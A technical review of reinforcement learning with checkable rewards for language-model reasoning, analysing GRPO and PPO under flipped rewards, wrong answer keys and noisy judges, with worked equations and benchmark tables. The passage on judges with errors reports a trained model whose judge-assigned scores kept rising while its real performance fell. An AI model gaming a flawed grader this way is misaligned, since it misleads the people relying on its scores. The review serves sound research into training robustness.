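# Corrupted and phrase-only rewards in reinforcement learning for language model reasoning

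## Training on checked answers, and ways to corrupt the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check, chiefly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out a solution, the program compares the final answer with an answer key, and training makes the solutions that passed more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models. Earlier training from human feedback used a reward model, a second network that scores text by how much people would probably like it. RLVR replaces the reward model with a fixed checking function. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular in 2025. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such rewards, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

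The check can go wrong. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a program that compares answers as strings of characters. It would reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the key has (6 − e²)/6e², though the two are equal. Errors like this raise the question of how accurate a checker has to be. From 2025 on, several groups studied that question by corrupting the reward on purpose, and some of their results also bear on what this kind of training teaches a model at all.

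### From a question to an update

Training starts from a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model produces several complete outputs, called rollouts, for each training question. It picks each token partly by chance, so the rollouts differ, and some may reach the right answer while others do not. The checking program then gives each rollout an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if not. The intermediate steps don't affect the reward, so a rollout with faulty reasoning still gets 1 if its final answer is right.

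*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a fairly typical set-up, with 57,000 mathematics problems, four rollouts per question and outputs of at most 4,096 tokens. A program reads the answer from a marked box in the output, converts it to a standard form (fractions become decimals, for instance) and checks whether it matches the reference answer.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy question every rollout earns it. The training algorithm therefore works with the advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, gets its expectation from the other rollouts for the same question. If a question has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage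 of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model produces four rollouts and the first two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. If only the first rollout is correct, the mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The correct rollout then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. The update therefore reinforces any digressions in a correct solution along with the decisive step.

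### Clipping

The update changes the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens in its rollouts. Sampling rollouts is expensive, so it is useful to take several update steps on one batch, but the model can then drift a long way from the version that wrote them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping, and GRPO took the rule over from their algorithm, PPO. Let ρ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. For each token, training tries to increase

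$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. When the advantage is positive, the quantity stops growing once the token has become 1.2 times as likely as it was, and there is nothing more to gain from raising it. When the advantage is negative, the same happens once the token has fallen to 0.8 times its old probability. Taking the minimum leaves movement in the wrong direction unprotected: if a token with a positive advantage has become less likely, the full penalty still applies and pulls it back.

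The limit is a ratio, so it allows larger absolute changes for more probable tokens. A token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before it is clipped, while one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping also helps keep training stable. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty on large changes.

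### The critic, and groups with equal rewards

Unlike GRPO, PPO estimates the expected reward with a second network, the critic, which it trains to predict the reward that an unfinished rollout will eventually receive. With the settings that Lv and colleagues chose, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point in the text. The critic is an extra model to store and train, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the memory saved as a benefit of GRPO. However, GRPO usually needs many more rollouts per question, because it can compare a rollout only with other rollouts for the same question.

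The two algorithms differ when all rollouts for a question receive the same reward. In GRPO, each reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) mentions that the question can still affect the update through a separate penalty, which many versions of GRPO include to keep the model close to a reference copy. That paper's training procedure sets aside the rollouts for such questions and collects more until it has a full batch with nonzero advantages.

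PPO can learn from a question even when all its rollouts earn the same reward. If the critic predicts 0.5 and all four rollouts earn 1, each has an advantage of +0.5 and PPO reinforces all four. This effect fades as the critic learns to predict higher rewards on similar questions. If all four rollouts on a hard question are wrong but an error changes their rewards from 0 to 1, GRPO gives each one zero advantage, whereas PPO makes the four wrong solutions more likely. Results about noise from PPO may therefore not hold for GRPO. Lv and colleagues used PPO, while most of the later work used GRPO.

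### Six ways to corrupt the reward

Experimenters have corrupted the reward in different ways, and much of the apparent disagreement between their papers comes from treating these as the same kind of noise. One difference is whether an error is fresh, meaning that chance decides it anew each time, or repeated, meaning that the same output is misjudged the same way every time. Gupta and Joshi draw a closely related distinction between random errors and systematic ones, which depend on some property of the output and which a model can therefore learn to trigger. Another difference is how much the corrupted reward still depends on the answer being right.

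| Corruption | What decides the reward | Errors | Information about correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips per question | The true check, reversed for all rollouts of a question with probability p | Fresh | Yes, if p is below 0.5 |
| Flips per output | The true check, reversed for each rollout separately with probability p | Fresh | Yes, if p is below 0.5 |
| Wrong labels | A match with an incorrect entry in the key | Repeated | None or misleading on the affected questions |
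| Random rewards | A coin toss | Fresh | None |
| Format rewards | Whether the output presents an answer in the required form | Repeated | Indirect at most |
| Phrase rewards | How many listed phrases the output contains | Repeated | Indirect at most |

Flipping rewards per question turns 1, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 1, 1, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. At a flip rate of p, a correct rollout receives an average reward of 1 − p over many questions, and a wrong one receives p. At a flip rate of 40%, these averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so correct rollouts still receive more reward, and the averages become equal only at 50%. Plesner and colleagues decide afresh whether to flip a question each time it repeats. Questions rarely repeat in the experiments of Lv and colleagues, because the 150 training steps they plot, at a batch size of 128, cover at most about 19,000 of the 57,000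 questions.

Flipping rewards separately for each output leaves those averages unchanged but disturbs the comparison within the group. If only the second reward in the example flips, the group becomes 1, 0, 0, 0. One correct rollout then gets an advantage of +1.73, while the other gets the same negative advantage as the two wrong ones. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, equal average rewards do not guarantee equal average advantages, as Plesner and colleagues note about their own comparison of the two schemes.

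When the answer key contains a wrong label, the checker marks the right answer wrong on every pass through the data. The effect on training depends on whether the model ever produces the wrong answer in the key. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label inactive if the model never produces it. All rollouts then score 0, and the question provides no training signal under GRPO. If the model does produce the wrong label, the label is active, and the rollouts that match it receive a positive advantage for a wrong answer. The formal definition depends on whether the probability is exactly zero, but in practice the difference is one of degree. A wrong answer that the model gives one time in twenty will appear in about a third of all groups of eight rollouts.

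How an experimenter makes wrong labels matters as much as how many there are. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) shifted true answers by random amounts of up to 10 or changed their signs, which gives errors that the model may or may not share. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used the model's own mistakes as labels. They sampled 64 answers to each question, took the most common one as the label, and trained only on the questions where that label was wrong.

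Random rewards ignore the output. In the main experiments of Shao and colleagues, each rollout has a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1. Chen and colleagues prove that a rollout's GRPO advantage averages zero under such a reward, but individual advantages are still nonzero, so the model keeps changing. Flipping each output's reward with 50% probability is equivalent. Flipping the rewards for whole questions at the same rate is not quite equivalent, because all the correct rollouts in a group still share one reward and all the wrong ones share the other. Chance determines only which set gets the higher reward.

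The last two corruptions replace the check with a fixed rule about the text. The format reward of Shao and colleagues gives 1 to any output with something inside the answer box. This is partly related to scoring well, because a checker that reads only the box will mark a correct answer written elsewhere as wrong. Lv and colleagues call their phrase reward the reasoning pattern reward (RPR). They listed 40 phrases, such as "First I need to" and "We know that". Each appearance adds 0.025 to the reward, up to a total of 1, with a penalty for repetition. An output with five of the phrases gets 0.125 whether its answer is right or wrong. The phrases came from the outputs of a model already trained on correct rewards, so the list may carry some information about successful solutions.

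### Benchmarks, scores and models

Most of these studies measure success on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. Many also use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder contest for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A year's AIME has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by over three percentage points. Researchers therefore often average over many attempts; Yang and colleagues use 32. The AIME 2025 questions appeared after the knowledge cutoff of every model that Shao and colleagues tested, so those models are unlikely to have seen them in pretraining.

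The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. The two can differ widely. For example, a model with a one-in-five chance on every problem has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@16 of about 97%. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large k, the model has most likely become more reliable at giving answers it could already reach. A rise in pass@k is better evidence that the model can solve new problems.

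A few families of open models appear throughout this report. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a general-purpose family, and Qwen2.5-Math is a related family with extra pretraining on mathematics. Llama 3.1 comes from Meta. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes its training data. The number before the "B" in a name such as Qwen2.5-7B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Base models have had pretraining only, while Instruct versions have had further training to follow requests. A base model's starting score can depend heavily on the prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both do much worse on mathematics when questions are written in Qwen's official chat format. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model.

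With correct rewards, Lv and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. The peak was 72.02% with 40% of the rewards flipped and 70.21% with the phrase reward alone. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards set by coin toss and gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Coin-toss rewards often did nothing for Llama or OLMo models, however. Lv and colleagues infer that the training mostly activates reasoning the model had already learned in pretraining. It is unclear whether results like these can support that conclusion.

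## Flipping rewards at random

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO at flip rates of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. When they flipped the rewards for a question, they did so for every answer to it. They used no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained only the critic for the first 20 steps before they began updating the model itself.

The peak score on MATH-500 fell from 75.85% without flips to 72.02% at a flip rate of 40%, a loss of less than four points compared with a gain of about seventy from training. Lower flip rates made little difference to the final score or the speed of learning, and performance levelled off within 150 steps. Training collapsed at a flip rate of 50%. Lv and colleagues also tested the models on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They saw the same pattern with larger swings, and the run with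 20% flips peaked higher than the run without flips. They attributed this to the difficulty of the two tests.

With 40% of rewards flipped, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B also came close to the score it reached with clean rewards, though under noise it learned noticeably more slowly than the 7B model. Llama 3.1 8B did much worse than both, even with clean rewards. Its accuracy fell as the flip rate rose, reaching 0 on MATH-500 at 30%. Lv and colleagues therefore limit their claim to models that already reason well. They do not mention repeating any run, so small differences between flip rates may be due to chance.

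### Why a fifth of the signal can be enough

If r is the true reward of an output, its average reward at a flip rate of p is

$$(1-p)\,r + p\,(1-r) = p + (1-2p)\,r$$

The p at the front is the same for every output, so it favours no solution over another. The expected reward depends on correctness only through the factor 1 − 2p, which is 1 without flips, 0.2 at a flip rate of 40% and 0 at 50%. Above 50% the factor is negative, and training would favour wrong answers.

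In PPO, the critic learns from the same corrupted rewards. If the model solves a question with probability a, a well-trained critic predicts p + (1 − 2p)a. The average advantage is then (1 − 2p)(r − a). When p is 40%, this is a fifth of the clean advantage, with the same sign. Plesner and colleagues derive the same factor for GRPO. The factor also scales the update, as long as no token's probability has moved far enough for clipping to apply.

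A flipped question pushes the model the wrong way, but a batch holds 128 questions. Suppose each question counts as +1 if it pushes the model the right way and −1 if a flip has reversed it. At a flip rate of 40%, the sum over a batch averages 128 × 0.2 = 25.6, with a standard deviation of √(128 × 0.96), or about 11, so it is negative in only about one batch in a hundred. At 50%, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is still about 11, so the direction of each update is random. Over a run at 40%, the average grows faster than the standard deviation. The total over the 130 steps after the critic's warm-up averages about 3,300, with a standard deviation of about 126.

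Real questions push the model in different directions. A change that helps on many problems, such as finishing within the token limit, is reinforced by rewards from the whole batch. A fact that matters for one problem is reinforced only by that problem's reward, and because questions in this experiment rarely repeat, later rewards seldom correct a flip. Training under heavy flips should therefore favour general habits over specific knowledge. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Lv and colleagues did not test it.

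Reducing the signal to one fifth does not necessarily make learning five times slower. Plesner and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, and they warn against reading the factor 1 − 2p as the speed of learning.

### Repeated runs on a coding task

Plesner and colleagues measured the effect of flips by training Qwen3 8B, a later Qwen model, with GRPO on MBPP. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with three unit tests each. The reward is the share of tests that a program passes, and a flip swaps passes and failures for all 16 rollouts of an exercise. The table shows the average score on 90 held-out exercises near the end of training, over three to six runs for each flip rate.

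| Flip rate | Signal left (1 − 2p) | Score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

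At a 15% flip rate, the measured loss is half a point, although the interval includes a loss of nearly three points. At 40%, the loss is 8.4 points, more than twice the gap between the two MATH-500 peaks that Lv and colleagues reported. The noise at 40% made the model less reliable but did not reduce the number of exercises it could solve in 16 attempts. At the best checkpoints, pass@1 fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, while pass@16 stayed at 89.4%. These pass@k figures come from only two runs per setting.

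Some details of the design help the model learn despite the flips. There are only 374 training exercises, so each one comes up about 33 times by the end of the period in the table. Whether to flip is decided afresh each time, so the effect of the flips can average out even within a single exercise. An output without a proper code block also receives −0.25, and this penalty is never flipped. At a 50% flip rate, the test results carry no information on average, but the model can still learn to present its code properly. That may be why the best checkpoints at 50% averaged 0.599, above the untrained model's 0.487, before some of the runs collapsed.

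Plesner and colleagues also checked this outside coding by training the same model on 250 GPQA questions and testing it on 198 others. The model scored 0.540 before training, and its best score was 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% flips and 0.603 with 30%. Each figure comes from one run. This experiment used a variant of GRPO that clips whole outputs instead of individual tokens.

### Flips for single outputs

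Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they considered flipping them for single outputs too mild to count as noise. In their example, a model writes several correct solutions and only some of them receive a reward. They argue that this makes rewards sparser and can slow learning, but hardly affects the final result. The example omits the wrong solutions that receive a reward because of flipping, and Lv and colleagues report no experiment on this point.

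Plesner and colleagues compared flips per exercise with flips per output, at a flip rate of 10%. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.891 with flips per exercise and 0.864 with flips per output, compared with 0.900 for clean training. For GLM4 9B, from another Chinese developer, the corresponding scores were 0.900, 0.866 and 0.905. The size of the difference is uncertain because only one or two runs used flips per output. However, both models scored lower with flips per output, which is the opposite of what Lv and colleagues assumed.

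A likely explanation is that GRPO compares outputs within a group. If all 16 rollouts for an exercise fail, flipping the whole group's rewards leaves every advantage at 0. If each output's reward instead flips separately with a probability of 10%, there is an 81% chance that some but not all of them flip. When exactly one does, that wrong program receives an advantage of about +3.8, because GRPO treats it as a rare success. In groups where every rollout succeeds, separate flips penalize correct programs in the same way. Flipping rewards per output therefore adds pure noise from exercises that would otherwise have no influence on training.

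PPO does not compare rollouts within a group, so this argument does not apply to it. Separate flips for the four rollouts may even cancel out better than one shared flip. Lv and colleagues' claim could therefore hold for PPO, which they used, but not for GRPO.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) also found evidence of lasting damage in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, where they flipped the reward of each output separately in mathematics training. Qwen3-4B, trained on the MATH benchmark, scored 52.24% with clean rewards, 39.49% when the program rewarded 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones, and 24.87% when these rates were 30% and 40%. However, they used a harsh set-up with no clipping, a fixed number of passes through the data, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gupta and Joshi point out that restoring clipping in a short additional test raised the score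 under noise by about 6 points.

### Weak models and the collapse of Llama

The same flip rate corrupts the rewards of a weak model more than those of a strong one. If a model answers correctly with probability a, the share of rewarded outputs that are wrong is

$$\frac{p\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-a) + (1-p)\,a}$$

| Flip rate | Accuracy 5% | Accuracy 20% | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
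| 10% | 68% | 31% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 89% | 63% | 30% | 16% |
| 40% | 93% | 73% | 40% | 22% |

When a model is 5% accurate and 40% of rewards are flipped, about 93% of the rewarded outputs are wrong. Training can still make progress because 95% of all outputs are wrong, so the rewarded ones are slightly better than average. But correctness accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rewards, compared with about 3.4% for a model that is 70% accurate.

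This may help to explain what happened to Llama 3.1 8B. At a flip rate of 30%, two fifths of the signal survives, twice as much as in the Qwen run at 40%. The average reward still favours correct answers, so Llama should have learned slowly instead of falling to 0, a mismatch that Gupta and Joshi also note. But the average leaves out random variation in the rewards, which still affects PPO's updates on questions that the model cannot solve. If all four rollouts are wrong every time, a good critic predicts a reward of 0.3. The wrong solutions then get an advantage of +0.7 in three cases out of ten and −0.3 in the other seven. The average advantage is 0, as it would be without noise, but each update still changes the model. A weak model cannot solve many of the questions, and if the random updates damage its ability to write readable solutions, it will solve even fewer. This explanation is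 an inference that no one has tested on the Llama run.

Low starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B also started at about 5% and tolerated 40% flips. Its low score may have come partly from the prompt and its answer format. If so, a few simple changes could have quickly raised its accuracy above the dangerous range, while Llama's stayed there.

Other experiments suggest that Llama models are not generally fragile. Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MBPP with rewards flipped per exercise, and its best scores ranged from 0.643 to 0.678 across the noisy settings, compared with 0.658 for clean training. Scores later fell sharply in both the noisy and clean runs. GRPO ignores groups in which all rollouts fail, so this result fits the explanation above, although the task was also different. El Mansouri and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2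 points on MATH under heavy noise, while Qwen3-4B lost more than 27 under the same noise. A model family's reputation for reasoning is therefore a poor predictor of how well its models tolerate noise.

### When the two kinds of error differ

A checker can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative), and real checkers seldom make both errors equally often. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. A language model acting as the checker produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

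Write FPR for the probability that a wrong answer receives a reward, and FNR for the probability that a correct answer does not. The average reward is FPR for a wrong answer and 1 − FNR for a correct one. The gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FNR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. When both error rates equal p, it equals 1 − 2p. The two checkers just mentioned have values of about 0.9 and 0.5.

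Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this gap into a theory of how training unfolds under GRPO. They treat a question as a choice between solution types, some correct and some wrong, and follow the total probability b of a wrong answer. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. Apart from a factor that depends on how the model spreads its probability over different solutions, b then changes at the rate

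$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[b\,(1-b)\big]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. The squared term makes learning slow when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If it is 0, there is no systematic change, and if it is below 0, wrong answers take over. Noise with a positive J therefore affects only the rate of learning and leaves its fate, the final accuracy, as it was.

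The theory assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, so it does not cover a checker that wrongly accepts answers containing a particular phrase. It also assumes small steps, and its equation describes an average over very many rollouts, which leaves out the random movement that may have hurt Llama. The model must also produce a correct solution at least occasionally, because a probability of exactly zero never grows.

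Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They sampled eight rollouts per problem and decided separately for each rollout whether to flip its reward. They measured pass@1 on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
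| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change of direction around J = 0 is clear. The claim about final accuracy is less secure, because the runs lasted only 1,410 steps and the noisy ones ended below the clean one. Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where the curves would end up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the effect of more computing power on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Additional rollouts per question brought quickly diminishing returns, and the gap to clean training remained. This counts against the practical advice that computing power can make up for a poor checker, but it is a weaker test of the theory, which concerns longer training rather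 than larger groups.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model changes the prediction. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that final accuracy under such a penalty is strictly lower with noise than without it. The theory of Rad and colleagues implies the same, because training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and noise weakens only the reward. Lv and colleagues used no such penalty, which may have helped their models at high flip rates.

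In the table above, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J, but on GSM8K false negatives did more. The division by σ could explain part of this difference. With J = 0.3 and an accuracy of 12.8%, σ is about 0.19 if all errors are false negatives and 0.44 if all are false positives, so the equation predicts learning more than twice as fast with false negatives. Above 50% accuracy, it predicts faster learning with false positives. GSM8K is a much easier task for Qwen models than the Python problems, so accuracy may have been above 50% on GSM8K and below it on the Python problems. Neither group of researchers has tested this explanation.

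Dividing by σ also makes noise hurt weak models more. El Mansouri and colleagues show that noise multiplies the GRPO update by J times the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. At a flip rate of 30%, the update shrinks to about 37% of its clean size on a question the model solves 70% of the time, and to about 19% on a question it solves 5% of the time.

Two noise processes with the same J can have different effects. In one experiment, Plesner and colleagues decided separately at random, for each group, whether to reject every correct answer and whether to accept every wrong one. When only one of these happened, all rewards in the group became equal and the group dropped out. With both rates at 50%, J is 0, and half of all groups drop out instead of pushing the model in a random direction. The best score was 0.781, compared with 0.599 for ordinary flips at 50%, although both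 figures benefit from the penalty for missing code. The 0.781 comes from two records of a single random seed, so it is only suggestive.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true reward on average. A true reward r produces an average observed reward of FPR + J·r. El Mansouri and colleagues solve for r and replace each observed reward r̃ with

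$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \mathrm{FPR}}{1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}}$$

With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 30%, the correction changes an observed reward of 1 to 1.6 and an observed reward of 0 to −0.4. A correct answer then receives 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. The correction also widens the spread of the rewards, and the spread grows as J approaches 0.

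This has no effect in ordinary GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean removes any constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale, so the advantages don't change. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this problem either by using Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but skips the division, or by dividing by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without noise.

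In Dr. GRPO, correcting with a single pair of error rates for all questions multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This restores the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it cannot identify which rewards are wrong or reduce the random variation. The table gives final accuracy under noise, before and after correction.

| Model and benchmark | Clean rewards | FPR 10%, FNR 20% | FPR 30%, FNR 40% |
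|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.33% | 69.40% → 71.17% | 62.21% → 68.31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.69% | 59.84% → 71.04% | 50.18% → 54.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.93% | 39.70% → 43.32% | 34.24% → 39.13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.76% | 51.01% → 51.70% | 52.56% → 53.02% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.24% | 39.49% → 45.16% | 24.87% → 31.58% |

Correction helped in every case but usually recovered only part of the loss. For Llama-3.2-1B under light noise, the corrected run beat the clean one by more than 5 points. Removing noise cannot explain that, and El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely.

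To estimate the error rates, which are unknown in practice, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions, put mistakes into half of the correct answers, and counted how often a reward model misjudged the answers. Correction with these estimates raised accuracy on GSM8K by up to 6.7 points. The method assumes that the two rates add up to less than 1 and that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. The experiments also used the same rates for every question.

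Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a similar "backward" correction, which needs both rates, and a "forward" one, which needs only the false negative rate (FNR). One rate can be enough because, if accepted outputs get a weight of FNR and rejected outputs get a weight of FNR − 1, the average weight is 0 for correct answers and −J for wrong ones, whatever the false positive rate is. Training then makes wrong answers less likely as long as J is positive.

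The false negative rate is also the easier of the two to measure during training. Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi. Cai and colleagues found that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and that the forward correction learned faster and was more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi put the gains with real checkers at 1.2 to 2.8 points. Both corrections assume that the checker's errors are random among correct answers and among incorrect ones, and the forward correction failed in an experiment with wrong labels, even with the true noise rates.

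### Judges with errors of their own

A language model that judges answers makes systematic errors rather than random ones. It may consistently accept a certain kind of faulty program, and training can then steer the trained model towards that fault. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with two such judges, which read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 0.704 early in the run, then declined to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones. The comparison cannot isolate the cause, because there was only one run per judge and the two judges differ in many ways.

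Lv and colleagues found a similar limit outside mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on requests for help and advice, using reward models that picked the better of two answers 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. The 85% and 75% reward models gave similar results, with a net advantage of 4% for the 85% one in direct comparisons. The 65% reward model led to clearly worse answers, although its 35% error rate is below the 40% of flips that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated in mathematics. Error patterns are only one possible reason, because the tasks differ and the weakest reward model's scores also varied much less. Still, neither experiment supports applying the 40% figure to a judge that errs 40% of the time. Even the 15% result of Plesner and colleagues applies only to flips that are drawn at random each time.

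### Are wrong solutions worth rewarding?

Lv and colleagues explain the tolerance they found differently. They suggest that solutions with wrong answers often contain valuable reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. Without such reasoning, they argue, so many mistaken rewards would have lowered the final score or at least slowed learning.

Wrong solutions may well contain useful steps, but this result is not evidence that they do, because training could produce the same result if they were worthless. At a flip rate of 40%, correct solutions still earn rewards more often than wrong ones. Over many batches, the rewards given to wrong solutions therefore cancel out, and training makes those solutions less likely.

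The run at 50% also suggests that the check matters. Moving from 40% to 50% changes the average reward of each output by only a tenth of a point. Wrong solutions contain as much useful reasoning as before and earn rewards more often, yet training collapsed because the reward no longer depended on the check at all. Tolerance of random flips therefore cannot show that correctness is unnecessary, since the reward in every successful run still depended on it, though more weakly.

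The experiment also does not prove that the model learned better mathematics from that signal. Besides wrong answers, the check fails outputs that run out of space or give the answer in a form the program cannot read. The fifth of the signal that survives at a 40% flip rate therefore rewards readable answers as well as correct ones, and a score that starts near 5% can rise a long way just because more answers are readable.

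## Training on wrong answer keys

A flipped reward and a wrong label both penalize correct solutions, but they reinforce different wrong answers. Suppose the true answer to a question is 12, and four rollouts answer 12, 12, 15 and 9. A flip turns the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 1, 1, so GRPO reinforces both wrong answers equally. If the key has 15 instead, the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0. The rollout that answered 15 gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three get −0.58, including the one that answered 9. If the key has 4,071, all four rewards are 0 and the question has no effect.

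The difference grows when the question is repeated. With random flipping, the rewards may or may not be flipped each time, but the wrong key always lists 15. The checker rejects every correct answer to this question, so its false negative rate is 1 and Youden's index J equals minus the false positive rate. J is therefore zero if the model never answers 15, and negative if it does. A flip rate of 40% gives every question a J of 0.2, while a key with 40% wrong labels gives most questions a J of 1 and the rest a J of zero or less. More training on the mislabelled questions cannot average out the error, so the model can correct it only through what it learns from the other questions.

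### One problem with different labels

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* shows that the effect of training on a wrong answer depends strongly on which wrong answer the key contains. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the dataset lists it as 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, and it sometimes answered 4.

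The table gives each run's best score on each benchmark. All the runs included an entropy bonus, a term that encourages varied output. One run had no outcome reward.

| Label | Can the model reach it? | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| 12.7 (correct) | Yes | 73.4% | 17.9% |
| 12.8 (slightly wrong) | Yes | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| 4 (wrong) | Yes | 57.0% | 9.2% |
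| 929,725 (wrong) | No | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| No outcome reward | – | 65.4% | 7.1% |

The label 12.8 did no harm, probably because a solution that ends in 12.8 has the same steps as a correct one until the final rounding. On MATH-500, the unreachable label worked about as well as no reward. The label 4 did worse. The model can reach 4 only through a mistake, and training reinforced that mistake until the model made it reliably.

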